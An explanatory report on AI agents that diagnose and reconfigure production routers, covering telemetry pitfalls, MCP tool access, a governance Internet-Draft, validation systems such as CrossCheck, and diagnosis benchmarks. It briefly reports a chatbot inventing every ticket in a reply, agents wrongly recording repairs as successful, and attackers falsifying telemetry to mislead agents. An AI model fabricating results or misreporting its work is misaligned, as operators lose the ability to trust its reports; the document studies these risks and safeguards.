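# AI agents with write access to production network devices: misread telemetry, wrong diagnoses and safeguards

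## How an AI agent reads, diagnoses and changes a network

AI agents for network operations are programs in which a large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, inspects the devices in a computer network, diagnoses faults and, in some installations, changes the devices to fix them. Engineers have done this work by hand and with scripts for decades. Most of the agents that researchers have studied can only inspect. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 systems for running networks and other computing services. Eight could only inspect, and five could propose changes or make limited ones. The danger rises with write access, which is permission to change a device, and it matters most in a production network, which carries real users' traffic.

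### Routers, switches and the paths between them

A network carries data in packets, small blocks that each have a destination address. A switch connects machines in one place, such as the computers on an office floor, and passes each packet to the right machine. A router connects networks. It looks up each packet's destination in its routing table, which lists known destinations and the next hop towards each. It then sends the packet out through the matching interface, the point where a cable or other link attaches to the device.

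Engineers enter some routes by hand, and routers work out the rest by exchanging messages under a routing protocol. Open Shortest Path First (OSPF) runs inside one organisation's network. Each router sends out a description of its own links, and every router assembles these descriptions into a map and calculates the shortest path to each destination. When a link fails, the routers at its ends send out new descriptions and the others recalculate. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) runs mainly between organisations, such as internet providers. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and they may pass the announcement on, so a change in one network can alter paths in networks far away. After any such change, the routers take from under a second to several minutes to settle on new paths, a period engineers call convergence.

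A router's configuration is the set of instructions stored on it, such as turning on an interface, running OSPF there, or opening a BGP session with a neighbour. Its operational state is what the router is doing right now, and the two often differ. An interface can be enabled in the configuration but down because someone has unplugged the cable at the far end, and no edit to the configuration will fix that. Writes include both configuration edits and actions that change only the operational state, such as restarting a BGP session, which can interrupt traffic.

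Everything an agent can find out comes through telemetry, the measurements and status reports that devices give about themselves, or through tests that it runs across the network. The main kinds are:

- Counters, which are running totals for each interface of packets received, packets dropped and packets that arrived damaged. They usually count up from the last reset, so one reading gives a total and not a rate.
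- Logs, which are dated messages about events, such as an interface going down.
- Routing tables and lists of protocol neighbours, which show where the device would send traffic at this moment and which other routers it is exchanging routes with.
- Active probes, which send test traffic and wait to see what comes back. Ping sends a small packet to an address and waits for a reply. Traceroute lists the routers along the way.

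Engineers traditionally change a device by typing commands at its command line. A program can do the same, but the replies are text formatted for people to read, and the format varies by manufacturer. NETCONF instead uses structured messages, with separate operations for fetching and editing configuration. RESTCONF does much the same over HTTP, the protocol of the web. gNMI handles reads, writes and continuous streams of telemetry. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Network Operations* (Rokui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which NETCONF or RESTCONF carries commands to the devices and gNMI streams measurements back. All four methods can both read and write, so an agent is read-only only if its device account, or software between it and the device, refuses writes.

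### One ticket, step by step

Bilal and colleagues call a system "agentic" only if it tracks its state from step to step, chooses its own tools or actions, and carries out multi-step plans, perhaps with human approval at some steps. In practice, such a system works in a loop. In a hypothetical example, staff at a branch office file a ticket reporting that they have been unable to reach the payroll server at headquarters since nine in the morning.

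1. The program sends the model the text of the ticket and a list of tools, with the inputs that each tool takes. The model itself only produces text, and some of that text is a request to run a tool.
2. The model requests a ping from the branch router to the payroll server. The program runs it and hands back the result: five packets sent, no replies.
3. The model requests the branch router's route to the server. The table contains one, through interface 3, the main link to headquarters.
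4. The model requests the counters for interface 3. The interface is up, with 48,211 damaged packets on its error counter.
5. The model writes a diagnosis: a bad cable on the main link is corrupting traffic. It proposes to shut down interface 3, so that OSPF will move the branch's traffic to a backup link. A gentler proposal would be to reset the interface by turning it off and on again.
6. The program applies the change, or holds it until a person agrees. The model then requests another ping to find out whether the change worked.

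This loop can fail in reading, in inference and in action.

An agent can misinterpret a correct number when it reads a device. The 48,211 is a running total. The router may have been counting since a cable fault two years ago, which someone repaired the same week, and the link may be healthy today. A second reading a minute later would have shown this, because the total would not have changed on a healthy link.

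An agent can read telemetry correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. If the errors on the link really are climbing, but affect only one packet in ten thousand, they cannot explain five lost pings out of five. The link's small fault is then unrelated to the payroll problem, which may be caused by a firewall rule that somebody at headquarters added just before nine, on a device the agent never inspected.

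The agent's action can go wrong even when its diagnosis is correct. The backup link may be out of service, so shutting down interface 3 would leave the branch with no connection instead of a poor one. The model may put the wrong interface number in its request. Or the agent may be reaching the branch router through interface 3, so shutting it down would also cut the connection the agent needs to turn it back on.

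Bilal and colleagues say the failures that language models bring to operations include incorrect diagnoses, outdated evidence, unsafe tool use, manipulation of the model's instructions and unrestrained execution. They attribute the danger to combining interpretation and execution in a single flow, where a misunderstood dashboard or a vague objective can lead to a change that takes a service down. The later steps also tend to hide an early mistake. The diagnosis of a bad cable follows reasonably from the misread counter, and the shutdown from the diagnosis, so a reviewer who looks only at the final proposal will find the plan sensible.

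### The Model Context Protocol

*MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes a model without tools as one that suggests a list of steps for a person to carry out one at a time and guesses at whatever it cannot see. The usual way to give a model tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its documentation compares it to a USB-C port, which connects many devices through one standard socket. An MCP server is a program that gives access to a system. It publishes a list of tools with descriptions and runs a tool when it receives a request. The application that hosts the model shows it the list and forwards the model's requests to the server.

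In the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification of 28 July 2026, tools are "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them on its own based on the context and the user's prompt. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call, and the protocol leaves the form of the interaction to whoever builds the application. A router's MCP server can therefore give a model write access with no approval step unless someone builds one.

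Juniper, a maker of routers, publishes such a server for devices that run its Junos operating system. *CLAUDE.md*, a file of notes kept with the server's code, lists six tools. Four fetch information: the list of routers, basic facts about a device, its configuration, and the differences between two versions of that configuration. Another loads a new configuration and commits it, which puts it into effect. The sixth runs arbitrary commands on a router. It is not a read-only tool, because although most troubleshooting commands only display information, the same command line also accepts commands that reset a session.

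In *Reimagining Network Operations with AI*, a demonstration published on Juniper's community site, Izquierdo (2025) connected Claude Sonnet 4 to six virtual routers through this server and a second one for Juniper's network controller. On request, the model listed the devices and set up a tunnel, a chosen path for traffic, from one edge of the network to another. When he asked it to simulate a failure, it disabled an interface on router PE4, which broke the direct link to its neighbour PE5. The routers detected the failure through IS-IS, a protocol that works much like OSPF, and the controller moved the tunnel to a path through a different router. Izquierdo reports that no traffic was lost. The model then restored the link and confirmed that connectivity was back.

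So one model with one set of tools can both inspect and reconfigure routers. The demonstration is weaker evidence about diagnosis, because a person had asked for the fault, the model knew where it was, and no users depended on the network. Izquierdo also warns that people should use the Junos server's configuration feature only if they want model-written configurations loaded and committed on their devices.

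Juniper's own advice is more cautious than the demonstration. Its *Network automation with AI and Junos MCP Server* (2025) recommends that, for now, a network operator validate any configuration before an agent applies it. *Managing Junos devices with context file* (2026) suggests that beginners give the server read-only credentials, write guardrails into a file that the model reads, and perhaps remove the load-and-commit tool. Read-only credentials are a stronger precaution than written guardrails because the router rejects any change the model requests. A guardrail such as "Never commit configuration changes without explicit operator approval" works only if the model complies with it.

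### How an agent differs from a script

Network engineers were automating repairs long before language models existed. A script, or runbook, might contain a rule that moves traffic off an interface and opens a ticket if the interface corrupts more than 1% of packets for five minutes. The script's author sets the condition and the response in advance. Colleagues can read every rule and test every branch before the script runs on a production device, and if a fault matches no rule, the script does nothing. Scripts can still break networks, but an engineer can usually find the rule responsible.

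Smith and Pai (2026), in *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management*, contrast such if-then rules with a model that can analyse a situation nobody anticipated, correlate different sources of data and propose a suitable response. Bilal and colleagues add that language models can read work orders, manuals and handover notes, which contain much of the context an engineer needs. They also point out that older methods based on causal reasoning and dependency graphs can locate faults with less computation and in a form that people can interpret.

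This flexibility makes an agent less predictable, because it works out its sequence of steps afresh for each ticket. Rokui and colleagues warn that such operations may be non-deterministic, meaning that the same starting point can lead to different behaviour, and that agents can depart from what their operators expect. Even after handling fifty tickets correctly, an agent may take a different sequence of steps on the next one.

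### Why a wrong write costs so much

A bad change to one router usually affects other routers too. When the branch router shuts down interface 3, OSPF advertises the change to every other router in the area, and each recalculates its paths. Traffic that used the closed link moves to other links. If one of those is too small for the extra load, it drops packets, causing problems for users who had none before. In Izquierdo's demonstration, this rerouting moved traffic around a broken link, but it also happens when an agent shuts down a healthy link by mistake. With BGP, the effects can reach other organisations' routers, which the operator has no authority to log in to and correct.

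As a change spreads and routers converge, counters jump, sessions drop and routes vanish on devices that the agent never touched. An agent that keeps reading telemetry during this period may mistake these effects of its own change for new faults and try to repair them. Smith and Pai would forbid any remediation during convergence because, they argue, automated changes may interfere with the network's own recovery and amplify the instability.

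A bad change can also cut off the access needed to fix it. Engineers and agents reach a router through its management access, which in many networks runs over the same links as other traffic. If an agent shuts down the wrong interface or changes the wrong filter, the router keeps running with the bad configuration, but nobody can log in to correct it. Unless the operator has built a separate management network, somebody has to travel to the device. Smith and Pai rank this hazard above all others. Their scheme forbids any action that might compromise management access, regardless of urgency or what the model recommends, and the interfaces engineers commonly use for that access are permanently off limits to the agent.

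### The governance draft

Smith and Pai, both of the networking company Arrcus, dated their document 25 March 2026. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most of the internet's technical standards. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, anyone can write a draft, drafts have no formal status, and the opinions in them are the authors' alone. A draft gains standing when, for example, a working group adopts it or the IETF approves it as an RFC, part of the numbered series in which its standards appear. Neither has happened to this draft. The IETF's records list it as an individual submission with no publication stream, and its "MUST" and "SHALL NOT" requirements are not binding.

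The draft has probably expired as well. Internet-Drafts are valid for six months at most, and both expiry dates in this one, 25 September 2026 in its header and 29 August in its standard notices, have passed. It has expired unless Smith and Pai posted a revision after 10 August, when Rokui and colleagues still listed the original version 00 in their own individual draft. Smith and Pai's draft remains useful as an unusually specific list of safeguards. They write that the ideas come from operational experience with such systems on production networks, but they report no trial, failure rate or incident that would let a reader check how well the safeguards work.

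Smith and Pai's framework covers a system only if it runs on a network device or has direct management access to one, consults an external AI model, can make changes without human approval of each one, and uses standard interfaces such as NETCONF, RESTCONF or gNMI. It excludes tools that only advise a person, conventional scripts, and monitoring that makes no repairs. An agent whose operator approves every change also falls outside the framework, although most of the precautions would make sense for it too.

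The central idea is to separate the model that advises from the software that acts. Software on or beside the device collects telemetry, compares it with learned baselines and, when something looks abnormal, sends the model a structured description. The model returns a structured proposal. A layer of ordinary code then checks the proposal against fixed rules, including the operator's list of permitted actions and a ceiling on risk. Another component applies the change only after the proposal passes. The software then takes fresh measurements to verify the result and either closes the case or passes it to a person. It logs every prompt and response. Smith and Pai use "autonomous agent" for this software and "AI Service" for the model, so their agent is a more conventional program than the one in the payroll example.

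Juniper's server restricts the model much less than Smith and Pai's design does. It has a tool for running arbitrary commands, which Smith and Pai prohibit, and it lets the model choose what to look at next. In Smith and Pai's design, the software chooses the telemetry, and they describe no way for the model to request another reading. This prevents many dangerous requests, but it could also keep the model from checking the error counter a second time and finding that the cable was not at fault.

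Smith and Pai write that the safety guarantees come from the governance layer, not from the model. Those guarantees mostly concern the form of an action. Suppose the operator has permitted interface shutdowns and interface 3 is not on the protected list. A proposal to shut it down then has the right format, a single target and a risk within the default ceiling, so it passes whether the cable is damaged or the model has misread a total left over from two years ago. The check afterwards could show that the branch still cannot reach payroll, but by then the branch has lost its main link.

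## Checking that telemetry means what the agent thinks it means

The error counter in the payroll example was accurate, but its total covered two years, not just that morning. In many telemetry mistakes, the number is right but the agent is wrong about the moment, period or unit it refers to. Engineers make the same mistakes, but they tend to know the quirks of their own monitoring system, such as how old the figures on its dashboard can be. A model has only the text that a tool returns, which often omits such details.

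### Old readings and clocks that disagree

An agent often reads a router through a monitoring system that polls each device every few minutes and stores the readings. With a five-minute poll, an agent that queries the system at 9:04 may get a reading from 8:59, before the payroll fault began. If the router has stopped responding, some systems keep returning the last value they received, so a failed router can look healthy until someone checks the age of the data.

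When an agent compares logs from several devices, clock errors can make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose a branch router's clock runs three minutes slow. The router logs a BGP session dropping at 8:58, and a firewall at headquarters, whose clock is correct, logs a new rule at 8:59. The session actually dropped at 9:01, two minutes after the rule was added, but the logs show the drop first, so the agent could reasonably rule out the firewall as the cause.

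Collecting data from a whole network also takes time. If an agent reads twenty routing tables one after another during convergence, the tables will mix old and new paths, and together they can show packets circling in a loop that never existed. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured a milder version of this problem on a large production network. It predicted the traffic on each link from the routers' forwarding tables and compared it with the link's own counters. The gap was within 5.6% on three quarters of links but reached 15.3% at the 95th percentile, mainly because paths changed during the measurement. Traffic into and out of a single router, which can be compared without collecting data across the network, matched to within 0.21% for 95% of routers.

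### Zeros, running totals and averages

Many programs replace a missing reading with zero, which makes an interface with missing data look the same as one with no traffic. Krentsel and colleagues describe a bug in a router's operating system that duplicated some telemetry messages. One message in each pair wrongly reported zero packets received. The network's control software, which did not involve a language model, treated the interfaces as faulty and stopped using them, causing congestion elsewhere.

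To get a rate from a counter, a program subtracts one reading from the next and divides by the time between them. The subtraction can go wrong because a counter has a fixed size and wraps, or starts again from zero, when it is full. A 32-bit byte counter wraps after 2^32 bytes, or about 4.295 billion. A link running at 10 gigabits per second (Gb/s) carries 1.25 billion bytes a second, so the counter wraps every 3.4 seconds.

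Suppose the monitoring system polls this counter every 30 seconds while the link is full. The link carries 37.5 billion bytes between polls, and the counter wraps eight times. The two readings differ by only 37.5 − (8 × 4.295) = 3.14 billion bytes, or 0.84 Gb/s, so the full link appears to be 92% idle. A steady 9.16 Gb/s would look like no traffic, because the counter would wrap exactly eight times and return to where it started. Whatever the link is carrying, the calculated rate is always between zero and 1.15 Gb/s, and the agent can't tell from the two readings how many wraps are missing.

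The usual remedy is a 64-bit counter, which would take more than 460 years to wrap at this speed. Counters also return to zero when a router restarts. Krentsel and colleagues' software looks for resets and excludes those intervals from its calculations, and an agent's tools should do the same.

Averages hide short events. Suppose a 10 Gb/s link is idle for most of a 30-second interval but full for 0.3 seconds. Its average use is 0.3 ÷ 30, or 1%, and an agent that sees 1% will probably rule out congestion. But packets may have been arriving at 12 Gb/s during that burst. The extra 2 Gb/s adds up to 75 megabytes in 0.3 seconds, and a router with room to queue 25 megabytes would drop the other 50. Polling every ten seconds would raise the figure only to 3%. The dropped-packet counter is a much better clue here because it is a running total, so it still shows the increase however long the interval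 is.

Many routers also keep records of which machines exchange traffic, but build them from a sample, such as one packet in 1,000. The counts must then be multiplied by 1,000 to estimate the real traffic, and an agent needs to know whether its tool has already done so. Short exchanges usually leave no record. A 200-packet exchange, for example, has an 82% chance (0.999^200) of missing the sample. So if the agent finds no record of the branch contacting the payroll server, the branch may still have tried.

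### Configuration, status and real traffic

An agent may find OSPF turned on in a link's configuration and conclude that it is working. But the two routers may never have exchanged a route, because a setting at one end does not match the other. The list of active neighbours would have shown this.

Operational state can mislead too. *The Case for Validating Inputs in Software-Defined WANs* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) points out that an interface can have the status "up" while something such as a badly written packet filter blocks its traffic. The paper also describes the "drain" mark, which operators put on a router to keep traffic away from it, often before maintenance. In one outage, an incorrect condition marked a series of working routers as drained, and the traffic they could have carried congested other links. The mark records only what an operator wanted, or what a program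 decided on their behalf. For evidence that a link is carrying traffic, an agent should look for byte counters that are rising at both ends.

### Output cut short before the model reads it

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, so the software around it often shortens long tool results. A large router's routing table can have hundreds of thousands of routes. If the software keeps only the first 200 lines and the route to the payroll server is further down, the model may conclude that the route does not exist.

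Agent software can cut tool output even when the context window has plenty of room. Sehgal (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that looked for injected faults in Linux kernel traces. Across 720 runs, the longest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window, yet the software cut 3,827 of the 11,189 tool results, about a third, before the model saw them. Every cut result was invalid JSON. The location of the evidence in the output depended on whether the faulty process had started early or late in the trace, and the agent's accuracy followed the same split almost exactly. In one production trace, the cut removed all 128 records of the fault. The agent could still succeed when it had another way to reach the answer. The traces came from one computer, not a router, but a long routing table could be cut in the same way.

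A tool that shortens its output can at least make the cut obvious. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 518 truncated results from programming agents. In 468 cases, the software added advice, such as how to narrow the search, and the agent's next action narrowed it 76.9% of the time. In the other 50, the software only marked that text was missing, and the agent narrowed the search 44.0% of the time. So a router tool that shortens a table should state how many lines it left out and give the command for looking up a single destination.

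Some systems avoid that loss by saving the full output to a file and letting the agent open the parts it wants, but this has a drawback. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compared pasting a simulator's report into the conversation with giving agents a table of contents. The agents worked out the correct value about as often either way, but they were less likely to give it as their answer when they had the table of contents.

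### How accurately models read telemetry

The test closest to an agent's daily work took place at ShowNet, a large network that engineers build each year for a trade exhibition in Tokyo. Nakamura and Eguchi (2026), in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, gave 105 engineers a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It could run commands on routers and switches from several manufacturers, but its ability to change configurations was turned off. The engineers rated 77.0% of its responses positively when checking the network's status and 58.7% when troubleshooting.

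Those figures measure whether engineers found an answer useful, and nobody checked each answer against the device's actual state. The engineers rated fewer than a tenth of all responses. Some failures were clear, though. One participant asked for links that ran IS-IS but had the wrong maximum packet size. The model needed to find the links and then check their maximum packet sizes, but it tried to do both in one command and got no usable result. Another participant asked for the tickets assigned to an organisation, and the model invented every ticket in its reply. Nakamura and Eguchi could not find out why.

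Graphs and series of measurements are also hard for models. *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) contains 750 multiple-choice questions about measurements from 63 real incidents at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Answering them requires identifying, for example, when an abnormal pattern began or whether two measurements were related. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 62.7% correctly. Two experts on such data, who took a quarter of the test, scored 72.7%, and random guessing would have scored 24.5%.

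GPT-5's score fell to 56.4% when it received the data as text instead of plots, and to 56.3% when it had the plots but no description of what they measured. On the simplest question, whether anything abnormal was present, it scored 82.0%. A program that always gave the most common answer would have scored 84.7%, although GPT-5 did much better than such a program on a measure that gives each possible answer equal weight. The experts and the model tended to miss different questions. GPT-5 correctly answered 11 of the 23 questions that both experts got wrong, which is a good reason to have a person and a model read the same graph.

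Letting the model write code to analyse the numbers helps in some cases. Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 746 questions about patterns in data. It scored 65.3% from the raw numbers, 70.4% when it could reach the data only through code, and 78.0% with both. A weaker model did worse with code alone than with the numbers alone. Agents that used code often chose a suitable statistical test but misinterpreted its result. On a second set of questions, the raw numbers alone worked best for spotting abrupt changes, which is often what a network fault looks like.

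In *TraceBench*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2026) simulated three mechanical systems, such as a bouncing ball, sometimes changed one property partway through, and asked agents which property had changed, if any. Agents did substantially better when they knew how the system worked and what each measurement meant. None of these experiments on series of measurements used router data, and they tested models from 2025 and early 2026, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often a current agent will misread a particular counter. But they are a good reason to tell an agent what a measurement means as well as its value.

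### Labels, structured output and a second reading

A tool can return the payroll counter as "48211", or it can return something like this:

```
device:      branch-1
interface:   3
measure:     damaged packets received
value:       48211
unit:        packets since last reset
last reset:  2024-11-02 08:15 UTC
read at:     2026-12-04 09:12 UTC
source:      router, read directly
```

These labels show the model that the total covers two years. The timestamp should record when the router took the measurement, not when the monitoring system passed it on. The tool should mark missing values as unavailable, never as zero.

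A model reading a table in a router's command-line output can easily take a number from the wrong column. A program that extracts named fields reads the table the same way every time. *Less Is More* (2026) cites research in which models that wrote code to extract data from JSON did 3–50% better than models that read the JSON directly.

Structured tools also reduce badly formed requests. At ShowNet, where the model had to compose commands from memory, 213 of 1,427 commands (14.9%) failed because of their syntax. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (2025) gave agents more than 30 ready-made tools with fixed inputs and outputs, and only 0.7% of GPT-5's calls produced an error. The models and tasks were different, so the tools may not account for the whole difference. Even with good tools, agents in some of the same tests saw persistent error counts and did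 not connect them to the fault.

The simplest check is to take the reading again. If the error counter is 48,211 at 9:12 and still 48,211 at 9:13, with traffic flowing, the link is not damaging packets now. If it has reached 48,911, the link is damaging about 700 a minute, and the agent should compare that with the number of packets received.

A second reading can mislead if it comes from a cache. If the monitoring system polls every five minutes, two requests a minute apart may return the same stored error count, making a failing link appear to have recovered. The agent should check that the second reading was measured later than the first. Ordinary code is better suited than a model to checking the times and subtracting the readings, because it will do both for every reading.

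### Comparing the two ends of a link

Two readings from the same faulty counter can agree, so some errors show up only when the readings are compared with another source. A link provides one because the devices at each end count the traffic separately. Suppose router A's counter shows that it sent 9.0 gigabits (Gb) to router B, and B's counter shows that it received 6.2 Gb over the same interval. The 2.8 Gb difference is 31% of what A sent, so either the link is losing packets or one of the counters is wrong.

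Small differences are normal because the two routers do not read their counters at exactly the same time. On the network that Krentsel and colleagues measured, the two ends differed by less than 4% on 95% of links. Some routers also count packet header bytes that other sources leave out, which led to a steady 2% difference between predicted and measured traffic. Neither effect is large enough to explain a 31% difference, but a counter that wrapped or reset during the interval could, so the agent should rule that out before going further.

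The agent can then use the counters on each router's other interfaces to check which one is right. The traffic entering a router should equal the traffic leaving it, apart from dropped packets and a little traffic that the router itself sends or receives. Suppose B took in 3.1 Gb on its other interfaces and sent out 12.1 Gb in total. The link from A must have delivered about 9.0 Gb, so B's counter of 6.2 Gb is wrong. If B sent out only 9.3 Gb, then 6.2 Gb is right, and the agent should repeat the calculation at A. If A's figures also balance, packets are actually being lost between the two routers.

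The agent could check this link with an active probe that does not depend on these counters, such as 20 pings from A to B. If the link were losing 31% of packets at random, the chance of all 20 getting through would be 0.69^20, or less than one in a thousand. Twenty replies would therefore point strongly to a bad counter, and several missing replies to real loss.

A probe has to test what the agent needs to know. A ping fails in the same way whether the request or the reply is lost, and small test packets may get through when large ones do not. When a ShowNet engineer asked whether an address was reachable, the chatbot pinged it from a router, and the ping failed because of a routing issue. The result applied only to the route from that router, which was not necessarily the route a user's traffic would take.

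Telemetry sources can check each other only if they can fail independently. Two dashboards that draw on the same poll will both repeat any error in it. An attacker can also falsify telemetry to mislead an agent, as Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*.

### Network controllers that acted on wrong inputs

Large networks already run programs that make changes without human approval, and wrong inputs to them have caused major outages. In a software-defined network, a central controller chooses the paths for traffic. Its two main inputs are the topology, a map of the links and their capacities, and the demand, the amount of traffic that needs to get from each router to every other. Krentsel and colleagues studied every major outage over five years in one large cloud provider's wide area network, which joins distant sites. More than a third came from incorrect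 inputs to the controller, the most common root cause they found.

In one case, an update introduced a bug that made the programs that build the map stop waiting for all the routers to answer, so the finished map lacked about a third of the network's real capacity. The controller correctly calculated the best paths for that map, but those paths could not carry all the traffic, and the network became congested. The faulty map passed the existing checks because they only confirmed that it was not empty and that no region was missing entirely.

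Fixed checks like these can reject impossible values, but a map with two thirds of the capacity was possible, even though it was wrong that day. Stricter limits may reject an accurate map during a disaster, when many routers really are down. To catch inputs that are plausible but wrong, a program has to compare them with the current state of the network.

In a 2024 paper, Krentsel and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called Hodor. It would collect measurements directly from the routers, repair any that were wrong, and compare the controller's inputs with the result. They suggested treating a difference of more than 2% between the measurements at the two ends of a link as suspicious. In their example, the measurements at the two ends differ for traffic from router A to router B, so Hodor would discard both and calculate the true value from router B's other traffic. Router B received 23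 units from elsewhere and sent out 75 and 24, so it must have received 75 + 24 − 23 = 76 units from router A.

Hodor was a proposal, tested only in a small trial on data from a 12-router research network. When the researchers replaced two of the 144 entries in the demand table with zeros, the method detected the change 99.2% of the time. With three or more zeros, it detected the change every time.

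CrossCheck, from 2026, is a working system based on the same idea. It makes up to five estimates of the traffic on each link:

- the counter at the sending end
- the counter at the receiving end
- the traffic that the demand and the routers' forwarding tables would predict
- the amount needed to balance the traffic at the sending router
- the amount needed to balance it at the receiving router

CrossCheck groups estimates that are within 5% of each other and chooses the group with the most weight. It first sets the value for the link with the highest certainty, uses that value to help estimate the others, and repeats until every link has a value.

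CrossCheck then compares these figures with the controller's demand input. One bad counter causes a mismatch on a link or two, while a wrong demand input causes mismatches across the network. On the provider's network, CrossCheck therefore accepted the input if the predicted and repaired figures agreed to within about 5.6% on more than 71.4% of links. Krentsel and colleagues chose both limits from two weeks of normal data to avoid false alarms. If a controller acts every five minutes, even a 1% false alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day, and engineers would soon stop paying attention to them.

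CrossCheck ran for four weeks alongside the real controller, without the power to affect it. It raised no false alarms and caught the one known error, a bug that the existing checks had missed. The bug doubled every demand figure in a copy of the database for most of three days. In simulations where the researchers removed some of the demand, CrossCheck caught every error of 5% or more and 74% of those between 2% and 3%. It still raised no false alarms when they zeroed up to 30% of the counters. That result depended on the repair step. Without it, the same comparison rejected correct inputs more than 90% of the time on a smaller research network with 30% of its counters wrong.

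Zeros were harder to repair than other wrong values because faulty counters at opposite ends of a link can both read zero and so appear to confirm each other. Missing path information was a bigger problem, and false alarms began once more than 4% of routers failed to supply their forwarding tables.

Neither system used or was built for a language model, but an operator could put the same kind of check between the routers and an agent. The core of CrossCheck is about 350 lines of Python and takes around ten seconds to run on a large network. But it needs counters from both ends of most links and a separate estimate of demand, which a company with a few branch offices may not have. It was also less reliable on the 12-router network, where errors in different demands were more likely to cancel out on the same link.

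## Testing the agent's explanation when there is a real fault

An agent can read telemetry correctly and still reach the wrong diagnosis, because one network fault usually produces symptoms on several devices, and many of those symptoms look like faults themselves.

Suppose a router's BGP session with an internet provider has dropped, and the agent finds the router's processor running at 98%. The routers at each end of a BGP session send each other short "keepalive" messages, and each closes the session if none arrives for a set time, often 90 or 180 seconds. An overloaded processor can delay these messages long enough for the session to close. So the agent blames overload and proposes restarting the routing process, the program that runs BGP on the router.

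But a flapping link, which repeatedly goes down and comes back up, would produce the same two symptoms. Each failure closes the session and makes the router recalculate its routes, which keeps the processor busy. In that case, the faulty link causes both the closed session and the busy processor.

### What the busy processor proves

Suppose that in past incidents on this network, overload from some unrelated task caused 10% of dropped sessions and flapping links caused 30%. Other faults caused the remaining 60%. These starting probabilities are called priors. Suppose also that the processor is busy in 90% of cases under either explanation. To update the priors, multiply each one by the probability of the observation under that cause:

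- overload: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- flapping link: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

The odds are still 1 to 3, exactly where they started.

The reading can still seem to confirm overload. If the processor is busy in only 10% of the cases with other causes, those cases contribute 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the total is 0.42. The probability of overload then rises from 10% to 0.09 ÷ 0.42, or 21%. An agent that considers only overload will find that explanation about twice as likely as before and miss that the probability of a flapping link has risen from 30% to 64%.

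The order of events can distinguish a flapping link from an overload. If the link is flapping, the router's log should contain an "interface down" message from before the session drops, and the processor load should rise afterwards. Suppose this order appears in 80% of flapping-link cases and 4% of overload cases. If the agent finds it, the odds in favour of a flapping link rise from 3:1 to 60:1, because the order is 20 times as likely with a flapping link as with an overload.

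The log could instead have shown the load at 98% for ten minutes before the session dropped, with no interface messages. If that pattern appears in 60% of overload cases and 2% of flapping-link cases, overload would then be 10 times as likely as a flapping link.

This test needs precise timestamps. A link failure can close a session within a second, so processor readings taken every five minutes will not show whether the load rose before or after the session closed. Many routers record their own load at shorter intervals, using the same clock as the log.

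Restarting the routing process would be a bad mistake if the link is at fault. Suppose the router has 12 BGP sessions, 11 of them healthy. The restart closes all 12, and the neighbours stop sending traffic through the router unless both ends support a feature that keeps the old routes in use. The router then has to learn its routes again, perhaps a million of them, on a processor that was already under heavy load. The link is still flapping, so the twelfth session soon drops again. If the link stays up for a few minutes after the restart, the agent may record a successful repair.

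### How agents settle on the wrong cause

Such mistakes are hard to correct when the agent stops at the first explanation that fits, or runs only tests that it expects to support that explanation.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 16 kinds of reasoning failure by studying how six open models diagnosed faults in two online applications. Some models blamed the component that reported a symptom instead of the one that caused it. Others placed a cause after its effect, fixed on one hypothesis too early, or kept a claim after evidence contradicted it.

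Their experiments also show how a model can miss a common cause. Accuracy often improved when the researchers withheld alerts about calls between services. When the models had those alerts, they focused on which service called which and overlooked other relationships, such as which services ran on the same machine. If that machine fails, all of its services fail, even those that don't call each other.

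The best model included the fault's correct location and type in its top three guesses in 36% of cases on the easier application and 9% on the harder one. The models tested were small, so the list of failures is more useful today than the scores.

### NIKA: 54 kinds of network fault

In December 2025, *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* introduced NIKA, a public benchmark for this kind of diagnosis. NIKA emulates a network on ordinary computers, generates traffic, creates a fault and lets an agent investigate with its tools. It has 54 types of issue: 14 misconfigurations, 10 faults in users' machines and servers, 10 attacks, 8 router, switch or controller errors, 6 link failures and 6 cases of overloaded resources. Combining these with five kinds of network, most of them in several sizes, gives 640 incidents.

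The researchers tested three OpenAI models on 150 incidents, running each model twice with randomly chosen faulty devices. The agent had to say whether anything was wrong, locate the fault and name its root cause.

| Model | Detected a fault | Located it | Named the root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-OSS:20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

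The gap between the first and last columns matters most for an agent with write access. In at least a third of incidents (89.0 − 55.3 = 33.7%), GPT-5 correctly reported a fault but failed to name its cause. Such an agent has good reason to act but is likely to make the wrong change. The detection score is also less impressive than it looks, because every incident contained a fault. As *FaulT-Bench* (2026) points out, such a test cannot reward the answer "nothing is wrong".

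GPT-5 located 97% of link failures but only 58% of resource problems, which tend to slow traffic without cutting it off. In several of the resource problems, the agent settled on diagnoses such as "link unstable" or "transient congestion" despite persistent CRC errors (packets that failed a check for damage), packets dropped from full queues, or losses in one direction only. Such diagnoses don't help an engineer choose between replacing a cable and moving traffic elsewhere. They are also nearly impossible to refute, since almost any later reading is compatible with an unstable link.

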